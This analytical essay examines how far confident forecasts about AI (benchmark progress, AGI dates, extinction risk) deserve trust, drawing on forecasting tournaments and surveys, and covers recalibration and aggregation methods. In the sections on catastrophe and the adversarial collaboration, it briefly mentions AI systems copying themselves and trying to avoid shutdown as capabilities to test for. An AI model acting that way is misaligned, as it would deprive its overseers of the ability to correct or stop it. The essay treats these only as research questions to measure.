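Some panelists dismissed the DeepMind remark because it came from a company. One wrote that a solution seemed well away despite optimistic predictions from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". A vested interest is a good reason to ignore a speaker's optimistic tone, but it doesn't make the claim false, and leaders of AI companies see unreleased models before outsiders do.

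Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He thinks people would have forecast well by assuming that what leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months. He also describes a disagreement between two confident people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict the recent progress in mathematics, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

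Todd's rule fits Hassabis's remark, but Todd devised it after seeing what happened, and an outcome is likely to fall within a range whose upper end is three times its lower end. His article also doesn't tally every prediction by company leaders. Leaders speak often, and people tend to repeat the predictions that came true or failed badly. Some of the boldest predictions, such as human-level AI by dates between 2026 and 2029, are still mostly unresolved.

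*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was easier to grade because it contained many specific numbers. It described one path in detail instead of giving a probability for each event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the quantities it had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months. Most of the events the scenario described, such as coding agents becoming useful but staying unreliable, were on schedule.

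The 65% combines categories of predictions because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the authors didn't want that subject to dominate. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The errors went both ways. The scenario's forecast for the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Its forecast for the leading company's annualized revenue was $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. According to Todd, the revenue gap was much larger by September 2026, when the forecast for the largest AI company was $38 billion and Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion.

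### What can a hit rate show?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public records of plain predictions about AI. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors grade in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 and graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

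When the authors write that something will happen within a year, it has happened about half the time. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of that figure would be six percentage points. This record is a reason to read their "will" as about a 50% chance rather than a near-certainty.

A hit rate doesn't measure skill unless we know how likely the events were. The authors argue, reasonably, that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Getting half the predictions right shows a lot of skill if each event looked like a one-in-ten chance, but none if each was an even chance. Anyone who bet against all 69 predictions would have been right 33% to 52% of the time, depending on how they counted the partial hits, but that strategy relies on the authors having already chosen which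 events to predict.

We also can't tell from the record whether the authors were overconfident, because they never said how sure they were. If "will" meant 100%, their Brier score was between 0.33 and 0.52, worse than always saying 50%. If it meant 50%, their score was 0.25 and they were well calibrated. We can't test whether they were more confident when they were right, because they worded every prediction with the same certainty.

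They could have usefully varied their stated confidence by topic. With half credit for partial hits, their predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two figures are weak evidence because each comes from only four predictions. Still, if they had felt less sure about deals and governments than about products, they could have told readers so with one extra word per prediction.

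Scores also depend on grading choices, especially when authors grade their own predictions. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a score of 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if they count as half. Many of the misses were early rather than wrong. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it came true soon afterwards. An investor who needed a forecast for that year could reasonably count it as a miss, but it would still have been informative to a government planning for the next decade.

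### Many results with one cause

Most of these comparisons favour people who expected fast progress, and most of them draw on the same few years of improvement in AI's mathematics, reasoning and coding. The XPT experts gave the four AI results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. If a single advance in language models produced all four, they count for little more than one result, and the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

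Adding the Millennium Prize Problems and FrontierMath to the list provides little independent evidence, because the improvements that raised scores on competition problems probably also helped AI with research mathematics. The number of forecasters also adds little independent evidence, since the XPT's participants had debated the questions with each other for months.

Researchers could separate knowledge from a habit of expecting fast progress by picking the best forecasters from one set of results and checking whether they remain more accurate on later questions whose outcomes have different causes. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. They include labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, both of which could stay nearly flat even if benchmark scores keep rising.

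## What does certainty about AGI dates or AI catastrophe tell us?

The most widely quoted forecasts about AI concern when machines will match people at everything and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Neither question has an outcome yet, so nobody can check whether the confident forecasters are right more often. Researchers have had to look for indirect evidence, such as whether people's answers change when a question is reworded, and whether people with good records on short-run forecasts hold different views from everyone else.

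### How three answers become a curve

Much of the evidence on dates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the chance that AI will reach a milestone within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. It asks the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

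In the surveys up to 2023, analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. If one person's curve is at 10% in 2040 and another's is at 70%, the combined curve is at 40%. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every job was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

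Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and showed that fitting a curve to a person's answers can change them. The curves were gamma distributions, which have two parameters and so can match any two points but usually not three. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% in the fitted curve. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The combined curve hardly changed when Adamczewski used a more flexible family of distributions, so the poor fits matter mainly for measuring how sure individual researchers were.

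Averaging also hides how sure individual forecasters were. Adamczewski found that forecasts for the automation of all occupations by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average falls between them and looks like doubt, although few of these forecasters expressed any.

The shaded band on the published charts can make respondents seem to agree more than they did. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is narrow because so many people answered. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

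### One question, four wordings

AI Impacts describes full automation in two ways. Some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. These are the median answers that Adamczewski reports from 2023:

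| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who forecast tasks put the even chance 20 years away when asked to name a year, but 40 years away when asked to name a probability. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect, moving the even chance from 20 years away to 70.

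The effect on apparent confidence is just as large. For a date 20 years ahead, the median respondent gave 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the wording. A reader who saw only the 2% would think AI researchers were almost certain that full automation would not come by 2043, while one who saw only the 50% would think they had no idea whether it would.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the 2023 survey, combines the answers about years and probabilities but keeps tasks and occupations separate. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect the world to have machines that do everything better than people and leave them unused for generations.

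Differences in how the two questions were asked may explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think of practical obstacles. Neither difference seems big enough to account for a gap of 69 years.

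Replacing "occupation" with "task" in the question moved the answers by 50 years, more than seven years of AI progress did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey put an even chance of automating all occupations 100 years away, in about 2116. In 2023, the same wording gave 70 years, or 2093, which is 23 years earlier, even though ChatGPT had been released between the two surveys.

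Question wording doesn't always shift answers in the same direction, which makes its effect harder to correct for. In the AI Impacts surveys, people expect later dates when asked for the probability of an event by fixed years than when asked for the year it reaches fixed probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey that used both forms to ask when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. AI researchers' median chance for 2030 was 22% with fixed years and 8% with fixed probabilities, so fixed years made the event seem nearer. For 2060 the order reversed, with 53% for fixed years and 65% for fixed probabilities.

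### Does a shifting answer show ignorance?

Someone who knows when a lease expires will give the same date however the question is phrased. When rephrasing a question moves the typical answer by decades, what people know about the subject must be compatible with dates decades apart. So if an expert is sure of a date for full automation but would have been just as sure of a different date under another wording, a listener has very little reason to plan around the first one.

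The table shows that the stated ranges were too narrow even by the respondents' own standards. The median answers for tasks run from 5 years (a 10% chance) to 50 years (a 90% chance), an 80% credible interval. The median best guess for occupations, 70 years, falls outside that interval. Even without knowing the outcome, we can tell that at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong.

This argument applies to typical answers, since each respondent saw only some of the wordings. A few respondents may have worked out views that rephrasing wouldn't change, but we can't identify them from the surveys.

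Adamczewski accepts that wording matters this much but still thinks the surveys are useful. He notes that a purist could call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable", but replies that scientists routinely combine measurements that differ in some respects. He adds that anyone who refuses to combine answers about tasks and occupations should also refuse to combine answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, as the survey team has always done. He gives tasks and occupations equal weight, takes medians instead of means, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

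Surveys that keep the same wording can show a change of opinion even if that wording biases the answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for automating all tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which is good evidence that the year's progress surprised researchers.

But the reply supports comparisons better than it supports dates. Nobody knows which wording skews the answers, or by how much, so an average over wordings depends on which ones the survey included. Readers rarely see such an average anyway. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for full automation, six of which gave only the date for tasks. Averaging also can't remove an error that most respondents share, as when the researchers in the December 2024 survey predicted that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054.

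Forecasters may also move a date because of new evidence. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose to keep even if it had to give up all its human researchers instead. By November, he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They pointed to an estimate by METR that one leading company was now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If that estimate is right, good forecasters should make a large revision. The change also shows how much a confident date from this group can move in three months.

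### Estimates of catastrophe

Disagreement about risk is wider still, at least in relative terms. In the XPT, participants estimated the chance by 2100 of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and of human extinction. These are the medians, with those for all causes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

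| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups agreed most about nuclear war and least about AI. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

If confidence is measured as distance from 50%, both groups are confident that AI won't cause extinction, and the superforecasters (0.38%) are only slightly more confident than the experts (3%). But the difference matters a lot to a government deciding what to spend on prevention, because the experts' estimate of the risk is about eight times as high. Odds show this difference more clearly. The superforecasters' odds against extinction from AI are about 260 to 1, and the experts' are about 32 to 1.

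The XPT's organisers also surveyed the public and found that this choice of scale can matter a great deal. The median estimate for human extinction was 5% among people who gave percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who gave odds. A member of the Institute's staff, replying to readers in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test that.

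AI Impacts' respondents look steadier on catastrophe than on dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers critics by pointing out that four versions of the extinction question in 2023 produced similar medians, three of about 5% and one of 10%. The 2016 median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5%. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it is weaker evidence that 5% measures anything, because every version required a percentage and 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely, but not negligible".

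The median also hides a long tail of high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on one version of the question. Attendees at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version beforehand, and their mean was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so their average reflects who goes to such events as much as it reflects AI risk.

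Recruitment may have affected the XPT too. About 42% of its experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the 3% and 0.38% are the views of those who stayed.

### Which participants seem more credible?

The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. After 38 questions had been resolved, they compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the risks.

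A correlation near zero could mean that short-run skill is unrelated to long-run judgment, but there are other possible explanations. One is luck, which has a large influence on accuracy scores from 38 questions with shared causes. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of −0.3 between skill and estimated risk would appear as about −0.16, which is only about twice the standard error with 169 people.

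Errors on different topics may also have cancelled out. People who expect rapid change did relatively well on the AI questions and badly on the green technology questions. If they also give higher estimates of AI risk, the correlation could be positive for AI questions and negative for the others. The Institute's summary reports only the combined result for all the questions.

Participants' estimates did differ by how well they predicted what other participants would say. The best predictors gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The Institute is testing whether this skill, which it calls *intersubjective accuracy*, can serve as an early sign of reliability when outcomes are decades away. People who predict others well have presumably listened to them and may know more of the arguments.

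However, the link could arise even if the low estimates were wrong. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and each member's guess at the median falls halfway between it and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.5% will guess 0.75% and score well, while someone who believes 20% will guess 10.5% and score badly, whatever the true risk is. To rule this out, researchers would need to study a group whose median estimate was high. If the best predictors in that group also gave lower estimates than their colleagues, intersubjective accuracy would look much more like a sign of good judgment.

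Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These risks have little in common technically, so the estimates probably reflect, in part, a general sense of how fragile the world is.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such people disagree. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not. The worried participants were all domain experts, suggested by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

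Both groups were forecasting an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the worried group's small fall, since half of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

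The participants' main task was to find questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them more worried. Worried participants said they would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. Even so, the Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

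In the Institute's example of how much a good test question could move one person, a worried participant starts at 25%. An outcome with a one-in-five chance would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the more likely outcome would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% might go to 3.4% or 0.4%. Some results would therefore make a worried person much less worried, but that person thinks such results are unlikely.

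The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which fill most public forecasting contests, were poor tests for both groups.

The disagreement shrinks over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore a confident claim about this century, and it would be wrong to read it as "AI is safe".

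### Why waiting settles little

The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance that there would be no catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 80%. If there is none, the outcome favours the sceptics by a factor of about 1.25 (99.88/80). A reader who began by thinking the two sides equally credible would, after 77 years without a catastrophe, favour the sceptics by only 56% to 44%.

| What happens | Sceptics' probability | Worried group's probability | Whom it favours |
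|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe by 2030 | 99.99% | 98.0% | Sceptics, by a factor of 1.02 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 99.88% | 80% | Sceptics, by a factor of 1.25 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | Worried group, by a factor of 167 |

The first row assumes that each group spreads its risk estimate evenly over the years from 2023. Only a catastrophe would be strong evidence, and it might leave nobody alive to assess it.

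Scoring will favour the sceptics even if they underestimated the risk. If civilisation survives, their Brier score on this question will be almost exactly 0 and the worried group's will be 0.04, even if the risk really was 20% and civilisation survived by luck. If it doesn't survive, nobody will be around to calculate the scores.

Some recent statements by AI researchers are easier to test because they cover shorter periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ten years without extinction would favor a forecast of almost no risk over a 10% forecast by a factor of 1.1, and three such years would favor it over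 a 70% forecast by a factor of 3.3. But if governments regulate AI during those three years, Williams's condition fails and his forecast goes untested.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He gives no date, so no number of safe years would refute the forecast. Confidence is usually measured as distance from 50%, so this forecast has zero confidence. Many people will hear it as the most certain of the three because it is so alarming, and 0.12% may sound modest although it is the most confident forecast in this debate. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) is about how hard it is to learn the answers in time.

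Forecasts about steps towards a catastrophe can be scored sooner than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. But many of the XPT's settled questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and those separate forecasters about as weakly as a decade without a catastrophe does. The Institute has also asked panels of experts and skilled forecasters about the biological risk from language models. An attack would be rare even if the models made it much more likely, so it is more practical to score forecasts of what the models can do. The closest settled example is the weapons rating that AI Digest's respondents wrongly expected OpenAI not to raise. Their forecast was too reassuring, but it was about a company's judgment of its own model, not about actual harm.

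One XPT question due to resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given it 1.09 times the probability that experts did.

### Does short-run skill carry over?

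The argument for trusting superforecasters on long-run questions is that we have to use somebody's estimate, and superforecasters have at least shown that they can weigh evidence, start from base rates and avoid wishful thinking. These habits ought to help with any question. Critics who reject the superforecasters' record can't offer a better one, because nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

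Part of their record, though, comes from expecting little to change, which is usually right but hurt them on AI benchmarks. The two sides disagree about whether the usual pattern will hold for AI, so success on questions where it held can't settle that disagreement. The Survey of Professional Forecasters gives another reason for caution, because economists' confidence in their output growth forecasts was almost uninformative beyond five quarters, and the AI forecasts cover most of a century.

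Superforecasters could reply that they learn from their mistakes. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030. If superforecasters always expected slow progress, they would not have given the earlier date.

A reader of the Institute's announcement listed forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his yearly contests. Three of them (the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and possibly Peter Wildeford) gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that these were very few cases from overlapping communities, but they are enough to show that not every forecaster with a good record arrives at an estimate like 0.38%.

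The adversarial collaboration suggests a more basic problem. Both groups thought powerful AI, which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, was very likely by 2100. The sceptics said 90% and the worried group 88%. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, each group's estimate is the chance of getting such AI multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe:

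sceptics: 0.90 × 0.0013 = 0.0012

worried group: 0.88 × 0.23 = 0.20

Multiplying group medians gives only an approximate result. The two sides' first factors are almost equal, while their second factors differ about 170-fold. A perfect record of forecasting AI capabilities would help with the first factor, on which the two sides already agree.

The expected arrival date of artificial general intelligence has some effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe. When XPT superforecasters assumed that it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, to about 1%. Evidence that they expected AI capabilities to advance too slowly would therefore give them a reason to raise their extinction estimates, but not to anything near 20%.

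The participants attributed the gap to disagreements about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. Smaller versions of the first and third questions resolve within a few years, such as whether a new model will try to avoid shutdown in tests, or whether a government will restrict a system after an incident. A forecaster who was right about many of these, and right more often when sure, would deserve more weight on how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone than one who had correctly predicted a decade of benchmark scores.

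## How much weight should a confident AI forecast get?

A reader who knows how someone's past forecasts turned out can convert that person's next probability into the one that the record supports. The usual rule for this *recalibration* works with log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. The number b corrects overconfidence. A value below 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes every forecast away from it. The number a corrects directional bias by moving every forecast in the same direction. The corrected odds are the stated odds raised to the power b, then multiplied by eᵃ.

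Suppose an overconfident forecaster says 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1, which is 81%. Another forecaster isn't overconfident but tends to underestimate AI progress. She gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to a new benchmark record. With a = 1 and b = 1, the reader multiplies those odds by 2.72 and gets 23%.

| Stated probability | Corrected for overconfidence (a = 0, b = 0.5) | Corrected for expecting too little (a = 1, b = 1) |
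|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% | 98% |

Neither correction adds resolution, because questions that had the same probability before correction still have the same probability afterwards. Both corrections also keep the forecasts in the same order, so AUC doesn't change.

Correcting for directional bias can still make confidence more informative. A forecaster who says 80% on some questions and 20% on others is equally confident in all of those answers. With a = 1, the 80% becomes 92% and the 20% becomes 40%, so a reader should trust the "yes" answers much more than the "no" answers. The original forecasts contained that information, but their distance from 50% didn't show it. Changing b alone can't do this, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

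### Where do a and b come from?

Researchers usually fit the two numbers by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the past outcomes most probable. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which gives a rough estimate for b of about 0.75. A b of 0.5 is therefore a harsh correction for people who receive scores and answer short-run questions. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so a reader has to replace 100% with something like 99%, or with the share of the forecaster's "certain" forecasts that came true.

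Forecasting records on AI are often too short or too one-sided to fit a model to. In the XPT, superforecasters gave four AI results an average chance of 9.7%, and all four happened. The best-fitting a for those four is infinite, because every increase in a raises the probability of the outcomes that occurred.

A track record contains less information when the outcomes share causes. With an average correlation of 0.2, 40 questions carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. If a forecaster said 10% each time and the true frequency was 23%, the standard error of a, the correction added to the forecaster's log-odds, would be about 1.1. A reader who estimated a = 1 from such a record couldn't rule out values one standard error away, −0.1 or 2.1, so events the forecaster gave a 10% chance might happen anywhere from 9% to 48% of the time.

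The right correction also depends on the kind of question. On the 41 early Metaculus questions about whether something would happen by a date, the crowd expected 17 or 18 events and 11 happened, which implies an a of roughly −0.7. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, which implies a positive a. Applying a correction learned from benchmarks to product launches would make the launch forecasts worse.

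When an event is of a kind that rarely happens, the base rate is a better target than 50% for adjusting forecasts. The first correction in the table pulls towards 50% and turns 5% into 19%, which makes little sense if such events happen one time in 20. Setting a = (1 − b) × logit(base rate) pulls forecasts towards the base rate instead. If the base rate is 20% and b is 0.5, a stated 95% becomes 69% and a stated 5% becomes 10%. In this version, b is the weight that the forecast gets. At b = 1 the reader uses the forecast unchanged, and at b = 0 the reader ignores it and uses the base rate.

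### Should confident people count for more?

Readers often want to combine several forecasts of the same event into one number. An obvious way is to give confident people more weight, and this can work. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, compared several ways of choosing a crowd's answer to questions about state capitals, general knowledge and whether skin lesions were malignant. Their figures imply that weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority vote on the 290 items for which people stated their confidence.

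Weighting forecasts by confidence assumes that the people who are right about a question are also the most confident, and that everyone uses the probability scale in the same way. Koriat's experiments show that the first assumption fails on misleading questions. It also failed on the XPT's four AI results, where the superforecasters were more confident and less accurate. Averaging the two groups' forecasts equally gives 17%, and weighting them by distance from 50% lowers that to 15%, which is further from what happened. These four results mean that nobody can take the first assumption for granted, but they probably share a cause, so they don't show that confidence weighting usually makes AI forecasts less accurate.

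Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their example uses two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model of how people might answer, the votes and the confidence are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
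|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Share of "yes" answers that people predict, on average | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only people's predictions of each other's answers distinguish the two cases. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expect to be outvoted by those who say Philadelphia, while people who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree. As a result, "yes, it's Philadelphia" gets fewer votes than people predicted and "no" gets more, which makes "no" the *surprisingly popular* answer.

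Choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items. On the items with stated confidence, it led to 24% fewer errors than confidence weighting. The gain was largest on state capitals (48% fewer errors than majority voting) and much smaller on general knowledge (14%).

The experiment on art prices may be the most useful comparison for AI. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they hesitated to call any unfamiliar work expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each person sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, but the majority vote counted that fact once per person. Many LEAP panelists likewise relied on the same record of one Millennium Prize Problem solved in 25 years.

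The method needs a crowd in which some people have the decisive information and know that others lack it. That may be true for questions about next month's models, which staff at AI companies see before outsiders do, but not for the date of AGI or the risk of catastrophe, because nobody has decisive information about those. Prelec and colleagues accept that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the method on AI forecasts, although the XPT did ask participants to predict each other's answers.

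### Should people with good records count for more?

Weighting people by their past accuracy sounds safer than weighting them by confidence, but the obvious version of it can fail. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a website where volunteers forecast 104 yes-or-no events in politics, business and other fields. They compared weights based on each person's past score with weights based on each person's *contribution*, which is how much the crowd's score on the questions that person answered gets worse without them. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and always worked out the weights without using the event they were forecasting. Converted to Brier scores, the results were:

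| Who counts | Weights | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive contribution | By contribution | 0.117 |
| People with a positive contribution | Equal | 0.135 |
| All 420 | Equal | 0.163 |
| The 220 with the best past scores | By past score | 0.199 |
| All 420 | By past score | 0.227 |

Weighting forecasters by contribution cut the error of the plain average by 28%, while weighting them by past scores increased it. Budescu and Chen point out that people tend to be right or wrong together, so past scores barely separate those who know more from the rest. That explains why weighting by past scores might not help, but not why it increased the error. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so some good scores may have come from easy questions.

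The contribution method also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events, though it did worse on the 16 economic ones. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multiyear geopolitical tournament. In a survey of professional economists, it improved forecasts of European inflation, but for output growth neither the weighted average nor the plain one did better than giving every outcome the same probability. 41% of those economists improved the crowd's forecast of either inflation or growth but made the other worse.

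The method is a problem for AI forecasts because it assumes that whoever improved past forecasts will improve the next ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some forecasters earned their reputations by predicting AI's technical progress, but that AI's future depends increasingly on politics, economics and culture. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture.

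Contribution weights also give the most credit for being right when the crowd is wrong. In AI, that has recently meant expecting high benchmark scores. If one advance produced most of those scores, the weights could mainly reflect who happened to be optimistic that year.

### Should the average be bolder than its members?

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue for moving averaged forecasts further from 50%. The first reason is that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. Someone who believes 97% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only three points, so random errors pull an average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this. The second reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is cautious because of what they don't know, which affects medians as well.

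For example, three forecasters each start at 50%, find a separate piece of evidence and move to 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would cube the odds of 7 to 3 and reach 93%, as the recalibration rule does with b = 3. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right and b should be 1.

People who forecast AI follow the same benchmark charts, company announcements and arguments, so the right b for combining their forecasts is probably closer to 1 than to 3. It can even be below 1, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should be made less extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds the practical objection that someone has to choose how far to push the average, and the best choice for one set of questions may not suit another. For example, Metaculus's bolder forecast did better on yes-or-no AI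 questions but worse on quantities.

The push should also start from the probability people held before they saw their evidence, according to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*. Suppose the three forecasters began at 10%, because such events are rare, and each moved up to 30% on separate evidence. Pushing their average away from 50% with b = 3 gives 7%, lower than where they started. Combining their evidence properly gives 86%. Many AI questions are about events that looked unlikely beforehand, so pushing away from 50% could make an event seem less likely when the evidence makes it more likely.

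### Would a correction for past underestimates overshoot?

Forecasters read about their own mistakes, so they may have already raised their forecasts after years of underestimating AI benchmark results. If they have, a reader who also adds a positive adjustment a will correct for the same error twice.

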